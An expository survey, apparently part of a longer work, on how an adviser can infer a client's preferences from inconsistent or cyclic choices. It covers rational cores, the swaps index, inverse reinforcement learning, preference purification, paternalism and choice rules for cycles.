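Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, look for the comparisons a person can be sure of. They think some choices are easy and others hard, and that it is reasonable to expect inconsistency among the hard ones. Their *rational core* is the largest part of the person's ranking that satisfies independence and fits with the rest of her preferences. To fit, it must meet two conditions. If she weakly prefers x to y, and the core ranks y above z, she must weakly prefer x to z. She must also weakly prefer x to z if the core ranks x above y and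 she weakly prefers y to z.

The adviser can find the rational core in two steps. He first takes the transitive core, then keeps a preference for x over y only if it still holds when he mixes both with a third lottery, whatever the lottery and the proportion. Reversing the steps can leave in comparisons that don't belong in the rational core.

Allais's gambles show what the second step removes. In both of his choices, tickets 1 to 34 offer either a certain $2,400 or 33 chances in 34 of winning $2,500. People with the common preferences choose differently between these two prospects depending on what the other 66 tickets pay, so the rational core leaves the prospects unranked. It still ranks a certain $2,500 above a certain $2,400, provided these people prefer the larger prize in every mixture.

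This definition also applies to people with incomplete preferences, but Nishimura's proof does not. He shows that no rule can meet all six of his conditions if revealed preferences are allowed to be incomplete.

### Never overruling a choice

In the view of Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a person's choices can guide an adviser simply because they are hers, whether or not they are evidence of anything else. They do not assume that there is a hidden ranking to recover. They call x *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. An option is an optimum within a set if nothing else in the set is unambiguously chosen over it.

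They prove that this relation never forms a cycle, provided the record includes her choices from every finite set of options. They show that choices between pairs are not enough, using an example just like the client's. If she has only ever chosen A over B, B over C, and C over A, each option is unambiguously chosen over the next and there is no optimum. If she also picks A from all three, then A and C have each been chosen when the other was available, so neither is unambiguously chosen over the other. A is still unambiguously chosen over B, and B over C, so A is the only optimum.

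This is little help to the client, who asked her adviser which of the three to take. The approach always counts whatever she chooses from a set as an optimum within it, so it would count A or C as optimal, whichever she took. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other relation with this property draws finer distinctions than theirs.

The approach can also fail to rule out options that she did not choose. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Buying nothing could be best for him in the shop with thirty flavours, since that is what he does there. But strawberry could also be best, since he chooses it whenever the decision is simple enough to handle. The approach counts both as optima, and his choices alone don't show which is better for him.

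A single contrary choice removes a comparison, so the relation tends to rank fewer options as the record grows. The loss may be small in practice. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2021) applied two methods that don't require a model of behaviour to standard laboratory and field data, and found that the methods typically left little ambiguity about what a person should select from each set.

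### Counting swaps

Sam, another of the adviser's clients, has the same three offers but keeps changing his answers. Over several weeks the adviser asks him to choose between each pair ten times, and sometimes asks him to choose from all three:

| On offer | Sam's choices |
|---|---|
| A or B | A nine times, B once |
| B or C | B eight times, C twice |
| A or C | C six times, A four times |
| A, B or C | C every time, k times in all |

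Sam has chosen each offer over each of the others at least once, so none is unambiguously chosen over another. Nishimura counts mixed choices as indifference, which would rank all three offers equally. Neither method uses the fact that Sam chose A over B nine times and B over A only once.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, use these frequencies to find the complete ranking closest to a person's choices. For each choice, they count how many of the available options a proposed ranking places above the chosen one. Each of these would have to swap places with the chosen option to make the choice fit the ranking. The *swaps index* is the lowest average number of swaps per choice that any ranking can achieve:

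I = min over rankings P of Σ f(S, a) × (number of options in S that P places above a),

where f(S, a) is the share of the record in which the person chose a from the set S. Using the total number of swaps instead of the average gives the same best ranking.

Suppose Sam's true ranking is A, B, C. His one choice of B over A then needs one swap, his two choices of C over B need two, and his six choices of C over A need six. Each time he chose C from all three, he passed over two better offers. The total is 9 + 2k. The ranking C, A, B needs one swap for B over A, eight for B over C and four for A over C, which makes 13, and his choices from all three fit it perfectly. The full list is:

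| Ranking | Swaps needed | Choices that do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9 + 2k | 9 + k |
| C, A, B | 13 | 13 |
| A, C, B | 15 + k | 15 + k |
| B, C, A | 15 + k | 15 + k |
| B, A, C | 17 + 2k | 17 + k |
| C, B, A | 21 | 21 |

If Sam has never chosen from all three, the nearest ranking is A, B, C. It ties with the ranking C, A, B when k is 2, and C, A, B is nearer when k is greater than 2.

The last column counts the choices that conflict with each ranking. It follows an older proposal by Houtman and Maks (1985) to remove the fewest observations needed to make the rest consistent. C, A, B is the nearest ranking by this measure only when k is greater than 4. When k is 3, C, A, B needs 13 swaps and A, B, C needs 15, but C, A, B conflicts with 13 choices and A, B, C with 12. The adviser would therefore recommend C if they counted swaps and A if they counted conflicting choices.

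Apesteguia and Ballester defend counting swaps by arguing that some mistakes are worse than others. Ruth ranks the jobs A, B, C, D. If she once took D from all four, she would pass over three better jobs, but if she took B, she would pass over only one. Houtman and Maks's count gives both mistakes equal weight. Apesteguia and Ballester also show that their index is the only measure of inconsistency, apart from the choice of unit, that has seven properties they consider desirable. Sam's case depends on one of these, *disjoint composition*, which implies that choosing C from A, B and C is as inconsistent as choosing C over A and, separately, C over B. Someone who thinks that Sam made one decision and could have made only one mistake will reject this property, and with it the recommendation of C at k = 3.

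Apesteguia and Ballester prove that almost every possible record of choices has a single nearest ranking, but the client's preferences are an exception. The rankings A > B > C > D, B > C > A > D and C > A > B > D each conflict with exactly one of her preferences, so they are equally near, and each puts a different offer first. If the adviser added one choice she had made from A, B and C together, the tie would break in favour of the ranking headed by the offer she chose, so again she would get back her own choice.

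The nearest ranking can also contradict the methods that keep only uncontested preferences. In an example from Apesteguia and Ballester, here with 100 choices, someone picks x over y 49 times, y over z 49 times, z over x once, and y from all three once. The ranking x, y, z needs only two swaps, and every other ranking needs at least 49. But she never chose x when z was available, so in Bernheim and Rangel's terms z is unambiguously chosen over x. She never chose z when y was available either. This makes y the only optimum among the three, although the nearest ranking puts x first. Bernheim and Rangel's relation leaves two options unranked when the choices between them conflict, but a single choice can be enough to rank them if no other choice contradicts it.

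### When the nearest ranking is the true one

Suppose Sam does have a ranking and some of his choices were mistakes. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that no ranking is nearer to his choices than the true one if, for any two options, he chose the better one more often than the worse one from the sets that contained both. They call this condition *P-monotonicity*, where P is the true ranking. If the record also covers every set of options, the true ranking is the only nearest one.

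The proof starts from any wrong ranking, which must have two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them changes the number of swaps only for sets that contain both, and only when the agent chose one of the two. Each choice of the better option then needs one swap fewer, and each choice of the worse option needs one more. The agent chose the better option more often, so the total number of swaps falls. We can repeat this until we reach the true ranking.

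Several familiar kinds of error meet the condition. Sam might misjudge the value of each offer by a random amount, with the errors for all the offers in a set drawn independently from the same distribution. He might usually choose the best offer but occasionally pick one of the others at random. Or controlling his choices might take effort, and he might put in only as much as the decision is worth.

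Houtman and Maks's count does not have the same guarantee. Suppose someone's true ranking is x, y, z. When only y and z are on offer, he picks z six times and y four times. When all three are on offer, he picks x ten times, y five times and z once. He chose y nine times and z seven times when both were available, so the condition holds. The true ranking needs 13 swaps and x, z, y needs 15. But 12 of his choices conflict with the true ranking and only ten conflict with x, z, y, so an adviser who counts conflicting choices would pick the wrong ranking.

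Sam's record meets the condition only when k is greater than 6. Across all the sets, he has chosen A over B 9 times to 1, C over A 6 + k times to 4, and B over C 8 times to 2 + k. Until C overtakes B, these majorities form a cycle, and no ranking can agree with all of them. For k from 3 to 6, the adviser who counts swaps would recommend C without support from the theorem. Sam may still have a ranking, because the theorem concerns the frequencies behind his choices, and ten choices from a pair are a small sample.

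*The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice* (Lu and Netzer, 2023) extends the method to people who divide a budget among several goods. Because a person can choose from infinitely many bundles, the index measures the volume of the better bundles she passed over instead of counting them. The monotonicity condition has two parts. Where her choices from a budget are spread smoothly over the bundles, they must be at least as dense at better bundles as at worse ones, on average across different presentations of that budget. Any other choices, such as a bundle she picks repeatedly, must be the best she can afford under every presentation. If both parts hold, no ranking is closer to her choices than her true one.

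The condition holds, for example, for a shopper who usually picks her best bundle but sometimes picks at random from everything she can afford. Her random picks count equally against every ranking, because if we draw two bundles at random, the second is better than the first half the time under any ranking. Only her deliberate choices therefore affect the result. The method also works if the probability of choosing a bundle rises with its utility according to the standard logit formula. Defaults and other presentation effects don't distort the result if they influence only the smoothly spread choices and cancel out on average.

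The condition fails for a shopper who makes more sensible mistakes. Suppose she knows that she should spend her whole budget, but sometimes divides it among the goods at random. Her choices will then be closer to a ranking on which all ways of spending the whole budget are equally good than to her true ranking. Lu and Netzer show that if she always spends her whole budget, redefining the problem as a choice of how much to spend on one good can solve this.

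It does not help with another of their examples, in which a person buys insurance and her attitude to risk varies evenly around its true level. The amount of cover she buys does not vary in proportion to her caution, so her purchases cluster towards the higher levels of cover. Within the family of preferences Lu and Netzer consider, those closest to her choices belong to someone at least as cautious as she is at her most cautious. An adviser who relied on them would sell her too much insurance. The method can also go wrong if people give their options limited attention because attention takes effort, or if they usually accept a default that is not the best option.

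With consumption data, there may be no nearest ranking. In *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) require utility to be continuous and to rise with consumption, and find that usually no such utility function fits best by the standard measures of misfit. They can still derive a robust preference relation from the data and use it to compare how well off a person would be. This approach is closer to the cautious methods.

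Two recent papers question the swaps index even for a finite set of options. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) argues that the index largely ignores violations of stochastic transitivity, such as the cycle in Sam's majority choices, and concludes that it is best suited to people who always make the same choice from the same set. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models choice as the product of two mental systems. In one of its examples, the nearest ranking differs from the person's true preferences even though the system with those preferences is dominant. In another, the nearest rankings are correct, but the index rates the more rational pattern of choice as less rational.

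### When every choice points the wrong way

These failures all arise when mistakes tend in one direction. Collecting more choices will not correct such mistakes, and even a preference that nothing contradicts may be wrong. Rubinstein and Salant (2012) therefore argue in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* that an adviser has to assume something about how preferences turn into behaviour.

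In one of their examples, retold here with cities, someone ranks four holiday destinations on two occasions:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | Oslo | Lisbon | Madrid | Bern |
| Second answer | Bern | Lisbon | Madrid | Oslo |

Both answers put Lisbon above Madrid, so all the methods that use only choices would do the same. But suppose that when this person mistakenly reverses two cities, she also reverses the order of all the cities between them in her true ranking. Her true ranking might then be Oslo, Madrid, Lisbon, Bern. The first answer swaps the two middle cities, and the second reverses the whole ranking. The only other ranking that could have produced both answers is Bern, Madrid, Lisbon, Oslo. So on this theory of her mistakes, she prefers Madrid to Lisbon, even though both answers rank them the other way.

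Another of their examples relies on a common habit, so it may seem less contrived. A café lists its desserts alphabetically: apple pie, brownie, cheesecake. On Mondays a customer takes cheesecake if there is any, and otherwise apple pie. On Fridays he takes apple pie if there is any, and otherwise cheesecake. If he came mostly on Fridays, the nearest ranking would put apple pie first. But he may be reading down the list and taking the first dessert that is good enough, or the best one if none is. On Mondays he is harder to please and passes over apple pie for cheesecake, so only cheesecake can be good enough. On Fridays he stops at apple pie because it is good enough and comes first. Given this habit, his true ranking must be cheesecake, apple pie, brownie, however many Fridays the record includes.

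### Calling the ranking the client's own

If Sam has never chosen from all three offers at once, his adviser can truthfully tell him that the ranking A, B, C fits 21 of his 30 choices. To say that this ranking is what Sam really wants, the adviser has to assume that the other nine choices were mistakes. Apesteguia and Ballester treat a low index as a reason to trust the nearest ranking, and suggest more caution if the index is high. But a good fit is weak evidence that the choices that don't fit were mistakes, as the café customer's Fridays show.

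The closest ranking also depends on how often the adviser asks about each pair. If he had asked about A and C forty times instead of ten, and Sam had divided his answers in the same proportion, A, B, C would need 27 swaps and C, A, B only 25. The closest ranking would then put C first, though nothing about Sam had changed. The adviser could give every pair equal weight, but he would have to justify that choice too.

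Some economists doubt that there is a true ranking to find. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise behavioural welfare economics for picturing a person as a rational agent with coherent preferences that her psychology distorts. If there is no such agent, the nearest ranking only summarises Sam's choices, leaving out those that don't fit. Bernheim and Rangel don't assume such an agent, since they respect choices in themselves. But for that reason their view gives the adviser no grounds for overruling nine of Sam's choices to make the rest coherent.

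An adviser might instead look for reasons to trust some choices more than others. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* reviews two proposals, one to defer only to choices that a person makes consistently across contexts and times, and the other to defer only to those she makes after rational deliberation. Either could help with Sam, whose preference for A over B is much steadier than his preference for C over A.

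Neither distinguishes among the client's three preferences. She has stood by all three and can explain each by counting attributes. If counting attributes is too crude to qualify as rational deliberation, all three preferences fail, since she formed them all that way. To dismiss one as a mistake, her adviser would need evidence that something went wrong in that comparison but not in the other two.

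## Inferring preferences by modelling the agent's mistakes

An adviser who counts swaps gives each of Sam's choices the same weight. As the café example showed, an assumption about how someone chooses can overturn such a count. A second way to infer a utility function extends this idea. The adviser assumes that the agent has coherent preferences, specifies how those preferences lead to choices, including mistaken ones, and then infers the preferences from the choices.

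Inferring preferences from behaviour is known in machine learning as inverse planning or inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers had usually treated an agent's departures from the best choice as random noise, but Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) objected in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that people's mistakes follow patterns. In one of their examples, someone smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats his mistakes as noise might predict his behaviour well and still infer that he values smoking.

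### From preferences to choices and back

Their model starts with a utility function, but the agent does not always take the best act available. Her chance of taking an act a is proportional to

e^(α × EU(a)),

where EU(a) is the act's expected utility and α measures how reliably she chooses. This is the *softmax* rule. If one of two acts is better by 1, she takes it half the time when α is 0, 73% of the time when α is 1, and 95% of the time when α is 3.

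Evans and his co-authors then add two kinds of systematic mistake. The first is false belief. The agent assigns her own probabilities to the states of the world and updates them as she learns more. If she walks to a noodle shop that has closed, an adviser can explain this by supposing that she likes noodles and believes the shop is open.

The second is a bias towards the present. An outcome that is d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its utility, where k measures how strong the bias is. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the agent would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so she now prefers to wait for the larger sum, though on the thirtieth day she will prefer to take the $100.

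Alice, one of the agents in the paper, sets off by the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Suppose that a doughnut gives her 12 at once and −8 one step later, while a meal at the café gives 6 at once and 6 one step later. With k = 1, her valuations are:

| | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (shop 3 steps away, café 5) | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| At the shop door (café 2 steps away) | 8 | 3.5 |
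| Without discounting | 4 | 12 |

Alice is *naive* because she does not foresee that her valuations will change. Beth has similar preferences but is *sophisticated*, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

To infer preferences, the adviser reverses this process with Bayes' theorem. A hypothesis θ about the agent specifies her utilities, her beliefs, her type (naive, sophisticated or free of the bias), k and α. After seeing her actions, he sets

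P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

Suppose he starts with two equally likely hypotheses about Alice. On the first, she prefers doughnuts and chooses carelessly. Her route then has a probability of only 5%, because she passed up the chance of a nearer branch. On the second, she prefers the café and is naive, and her route has a probability of 20%. After seeing her route, he should be 80% confident of the second hypothesis. The full model considers many values of each quantity at once, and estimates how strong her preferences are as well as their order. If Alice is naive, the café must be better for her than the doughnut, but not by so much that she would have resisted the doughnut.

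### Comparing the model with people

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of ordinary people. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw the agent go to the café on two trips, then rated four explanations of the new trip. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it.

In the second, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's, without knowing what either preferred or believed. The researchers sorted the answers into categories, and the participants and the model had the same top three. Both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. Temptation fits these routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

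In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once, the second time by Beth's roundabout route. The ranking closest to these choices puts doughnuts first, but 54% of the participants thought the agent preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 59%.

The margin of error on the 54% was seven points, so participants may have been evenly split. The result is still evidence that people do not simply count choices. It is weaker evidence that the method identifies what someone wants, because the agents were imaginary and the researchers could compare the model only with other people's guesses. They listed finding a better standard as a priority. The conclusion that Alice prefers the café also involves a value judgement, since it relies on her undiscounted utilities, and she would disagree with it when standing at the shop door.

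### What later work has added

Recent models include more kinds of mistake. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who tended to notice or ignore particular hazards. The researchers knew the drivers' goals and inferred only their biases. They could recover a tendency to ignore traffic cones, which carried a 10-point penalty if hit, more easily than a tendency to ignore parked cars, which carried a 100-point penalty. The higher penalty made drivers attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so that bias was harder to infer from their behaviour.

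*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated preferences together with discounting, short-sighted planning, repetition of earlier actions and occasional lapses. The subjects were language models instructed to play people with 24 different sets of priorities. Estimating preferences and mistakes together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did. A model fitted to one game also helped predict choices in others, but preferences measured with standard questionnaires did not consistently help. Predicting new choices is a stronger test than agreement with onlookers, but a model could also predict well while misjudging the smoker.

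Other work relaxes the assumption that an agent always chooses in the same way. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an agent who starts out choosing badly and improves. They prove that some methods can recover her preferences in some settings, and that no method can guarantee this in others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets the reliability parameter, the counterpart of α, vary between choices, so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less. An adviser who knew which answers Sam gave when tired could likewise give them less weight.

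Someone still has to decide which explanations to consider. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes hypotheses, such as that a diner likes Japanese food best, and inverse planning weighs them against the diner's actions. *AutoToM* (2025) also automates the choice of a model of the agent and adjusts that model as needed. Economists have their own methods for estimating preferences from sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys these alongside the work in machine learning, including models in which people act on false beliefs or in which attending to information takes effort.

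Even if an agent makes no systematic mistakes, her choices fit more than one utility function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that we can add any amount Φ(s) to her utility for being in a situation s, provided that we subtract the discounted expected value of Φ in the next situation. Over time, each subtraction cancels the next addition, leaving only the first addition. That amount is the same whatever she does, so her best course of action does not change. An adviser who wants to know what she should do in the same circumstances therefore doesn't need to resolve this ambiguity.

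### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

A more serious ambiguity arises when the adviser does not know how the agent makes mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model an agent as a *reward function* R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour. Any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π is an explanation of her behaviour π.

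The client's choice of C over A fits at least three explanations:

| Reading | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A liking for C | C more than A | She takes what she wants more |
| A mistake | A more than C | She usually takes what she wants more, but went wrong here |
| Systematic choice of the worse | A more than C | She always takes what she wants less |

The last two both imply that she prefers A to C, but they differ about her other choices. If her only mistake was choosing C over A, her ranking is A, B, C, D and she should take A. If she always takes what she wants less, her cycle runs the other way and she wants D more than any of the offers, so her adviser should tell her to stay where she is.

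More observation would not rule out this advice, though nobody would give it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function still fits, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the person wants. They also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the observer follows on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

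Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Consider some explanations of everything Ruth does:

- She wants nothing, and just happens to behave this way.
- In every situation, she wants to do exactly what she does, and she does what she most wants.
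- In every situation, she hates what she does more than any alternative, and she always does what she most hates.

Each of these is little more than a record of her behaviour and a short instruction. No explanation can be much simpler, because it has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour. A sensible explanation needs more information, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

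We also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we reverse everything Ruth wants and have her planner pursue the reverse of whatever it is given, the two changes cancel, and the new explanation is only slightly longer. The softmax rule has the same symmetry, since α × U stays the same if we change the sign of both α and U. Evans and his co-authors exclude the reversed explanation by assuming that α is not negative. That assumption is sensible, but they could not have learned it from anybody's choices.

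Program length depends on the programming language, so the right explanation could be the shortest in a language designed to make it so. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate explanations are among the simplest in any reasonable language. They only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, and support this partly by pointing out how much human judgements of rationality vary. People still infer preferences all the time and often agree, which suggests to Armstrong and Mindermann that we share *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

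### Looking for an inner rational agent

Economists who want to measure welfare face the same problem. Daniel Hausman coined the term *preference purification* for reconstructing what a person would have preferred if faulty reasoning had not distorted her choices. Infante and colleagues doubt that people contain the inner rational agent this requires, and object that economists have not explained how such an agent would reason its way to coherent preferences.

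In one experiment, students put a value on a coffee mug. Those who chose between receiving the mug and receiving money valued it at a median of $3.12. Those who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, so a theorist can say that something has gone wrong, but not whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. In another study, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier. This does not show that they really wanted a healthy snack such as an apple, just as Alice's change of mind does not show that she really wanted the café.

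Infante and his co-authors argue that even perfect reasoning may not settle what an agent prefers, contrary to what a purifier might say. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent, and SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's feelings but has unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't determine how to trade health against enjoyment, he can follow his inclination towards the more prominent dish without making any error. If he made himself consistent by picking a ranking arbitrarily, that would not show that Joe had the same ranking all along.

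The argument is compatible with calling some choices mistakes. When energy suppliers offer the same product at different prices, we can safely assume that customers would rather pay less, so a customer who misreads a complicated tariff and pays more has made a mistake. We can judge this choice because price gives an objective ranking of the offers. The client has no such standard for comparing a better salary with a better location. A realist about utility could say that she still wants one offer most, but would need evidence for that claim.

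Defenders of purification have tried to explain it without an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality (how a person reasons) from structural rationality (how her attitudes fit together) and uses the second to explain purification. The purified preferences then need not come from any hidden process, which answers the psychological objection. But an adviser could not tell from structural rationality alone which ranking to attribute to the client.

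In *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), the critics also acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the problem as an impossibility result. It finds that theories differ mainly in whether they infer a person's welfare by assuming that it does not depend on context or by assuming consumer sovereignty. Joe's case shows the tension between these assumptions, because a single verdict on cake and fruit has to overrule one of his choices.

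### When correcting a choice is paternalist

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, raises a dilemma for an adviser who says he overrules his client only to give her what she wants. If the coherent preferences he appeals to are actual states of her mind, she must be acting against her own better judgement whenever she is inconsistent. That is implausible for people who make the common choices in Allais's problem. If they are only the preferences she would have under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with her. In Thoma's example, someone would lose all desire to read if she already knew everything reading could teach her, but it does not follow that she has no interest in reading now.

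Thoma's solution is to start from desires about the features of the options, such as the taste, cost and healthiness of a snack. A preference is then a judgement about which option best serves those desires, and it can be mistaken by the person's own standards. Suppose a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoids a mince pie because she does not know it is meat-free. An adviser who disregards this choice corrects her view of the means without changing her ends. Philosophers call this *means paternalism*.

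But desires can also be too vague to rank the options. Thoma thinks it plausible that they often are, and that an adviser who imposes a complete ranking in such cases overrules choices that were never against the person's interests. She therefore defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach against Infante and his co-authors, who classed it as a form of purification. In her version, the adviser respects a choice unless there is clear evidence that the person misunderstood the options, and accepts that the remaining conflicts may have no answer. By this standard, none of the client's preferences is a mistake, because she knows the salary, work and location of every job.

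Correcting for a recognised bias can also change more than a person's choice of means. Suppose someone is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or D, where A is worth 1 to her and D is worth 0. A prospect theorist might conclude that she gives the 50% chance of A a weight of only 0.4, so B is worth 0.4. If he treats her weighting as a bias and restores the true probability, the gamble is worth 0.5 and he should tell her to choose it over B. In *Merely Means Paternalist?* (2023), Thoma objects to such corrections even if expected utility theory is the right standard and prospect theory describes people accurately. She doubts that the model's utilities measure what its users intend, and she argues that the correction imposes risk neutrality. If the woman's caution is part of how she wants to pursue her goals, the adviser has replaced it with his own attitude to risk.

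Means paternalism may be objectionable even when the adviser is right. Thoma notes that many liberals defer to people's judgement about what is good for them, even when that judgement is wrong. It is not obvious why liberals should stop deferring when people are wrong about how to get what they want.

### Assumptions that would break the tie

The adviser could ask the client which of her choices was a mistake. This respects her authority over her own preferences and excludes most of the absurd explanations. But people's judgments about their own mistakes are unstable. Savage first made the common choices in Allais's problem, which conflict with his axioms, and reassured himself about the axioms only after redescribing the gambles as a draw of numbered tickets. When Slovic and Tversky argued with participants about the same problem, some changed their minds about which answer was rational.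 Armstrong and Mindermann add that the order of questions can affect how people describe their values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. In any case, the client has considered her three preferences together and found no mistake.

Alternatively, the adviser could rely on a list of known biases, as Evans and his co-authors did. This works well if the list is complete. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues warn in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a bias missing from the list could lead to false conclusions about what a person wants. And even when we know about a bias, we may not know how to correct it, as the two prices for the mug showed.

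The adviser could also assume that the client's mind works much like other people's. He could study the mistakes people make when we know what they want, as with energy tariffs, and expect similar mistakes from her. He would then have to assume that mistakes about tariffs resemble mistakes about careers, and that she is not unusual. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general principle, *resource rationality*, on which many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time and attention. This explains why someone might compare jobs by counting attributes, and gives the adviser a reason to put more weight on decisions she made after longer thought. It also makes the reversed explanation unattractive, since nobody would spend scarce effort on getting what they least want. But it presupposes that people are broadly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt one version of the idea, which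 treats biases as optimal in the environment where humans evolved, because human goals differ from what evolution selects for.

These assumptions help to find a utility function only if the person has one. Zhi-Xuan et al. argue that a utility function puts all of a person's values on one scale, whereas people may be unable to compare some of them. They propose a three-stage model of decisions in which a person evaluates the options by each of her values, combines these evaluations as far as she can, and then chooses. An adviser using this model would record how the client ranks the options by pay, interest and location, and separately consider how she combines these rankings, since the combination may leave some options unranked.

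The adviser should tell the client which assumption he is making. Sugden similarly argues that public decision-makers should state their value judgements openly and not present them as discoveries about people's true preferences.

Even the right assumption might not be enough. Suppose the adviser knows that the client wants the job with the highest total score across her three attributes, and that her only mistake is to count attributes and ignore the margins. Her scores might be:

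| | Pay | Interest | Location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 5 | 19 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

She should then take A. But if A scored 6 for pay and C scored 10 for location, she would make the same choices, and C would be best, with a total of 19 to A's 15. Other scores would put B first. D comes last on any scores that fit her rankings, so the adviser can be confident that she should leave her current job. To rank the offers, he would have to ask her how much one attribute matters compared with another.

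## Choosing an act when no utility function has been recovered

If the client cannot say how much pay matters to her compared with interest or location, her adviser has no way to rank the three offers. She still has to take a job, so he needs a rule for working out, from her stated preferences alone, which jobs she may choose.

### A single choice with gaps

For someone whose preferences have gaps but no cycles, one such rule is to choose any option as long as he doesn't prefer another available option to it. Theorists call these options *maximal*. The man who cannot compare the army with the priesthood may choose either. If a better-paid army post is also open to him, he may choose that post or the priesthood, but not the ordinary army post.

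A second rule permits any option ranked first by at least one of the utility functions that fit his preferences. As long as he has preferences only between outcomes that are certain, the two rules permit the same options. If he prefers nothing else to the priesthood, one coherent way of filling the gaps in his preferences puts the priesthood first, and the set includes a utility function that matches that ranking.

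The rules can disagree once he has preferences about gambles. Suppose he could also become a teacher, and has no preference between teaching and either of the other careers. But he would rather toss a coin between the army and the priesthood than teach. Two of the functions that fit these preferences are:

| | Army | Priesthood | Coin toss | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
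| Second function | 0 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Because he prefers the coin toss, every function in the set must give teaching less than the average of the other two careers, so each function ranks at least one of them above teaching. The second rule therefore forbids him to teach, while the first allows it because he prefers neither of them to teaching.

One argument for the second rule is that, however he settled his conflict, he would have a better choice than teaching. But he has not settled it, and a man torn between two callings might reasonably want a job that suits both sides of him tolerably well. If he really can toss a coin and act on the result, both rules exclude teaching, because the toss is then one of his options and he prefers it to teaching.

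### A single choice from a cycle

Neither rule permits the client to choose any of her jobs, since none is maximal and no utility function fits her preferences. Yet she clearly should not stay at D, and a rule for cyclic preferences should at least exclude that option.

One job beats another if the client prefers it. The *top cycle* is the smallest set of options whose members all beat everything outside the set. Her top cycle is A, B and C. A rule that permits any member of the top cycle and nothing else lets her take any of the offers but not stay in her current job.

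Under another rule, she may take any option that no other option covers. One option *covers* a second if it beats the second and everything that the second beats. All three offers cover D, which beats nothing, but none of them covers another. For example, C beats A but does not beat B, which A beats.

The rules agree so far. Now suppose firm A also offers her A−, the same job at slightly lower pay. A− still pays more than B, so she prefers it to B for its pay and location. She prefers C to A− for its interest and location, and she prefers A to A−.

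| Job | Jobs it beats |
|---|---|
| A | A−, B, D |
| A− | B, D |
| B | C, D |
| C | A, A−, D |
| D | None |

The top cycle now includes A−. Leaving it out would mean also leaving out B, which does not beat A−, then C, which does not beat B, and then A, which does not beat C. The first rule therefore lets the client take a pay cut for nothing. The covering rule does not, because A beats A− and both jobs that A− beats, B and D. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, considers versions of both rules that Schwartz had proposed, and works with the covering rule.

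That seems the right choice between them, but it permits the client to take any of the three offers, even over another that she prefers. Under the covering rule, she may take A when all three are open, but she would have to take C if B fell through.

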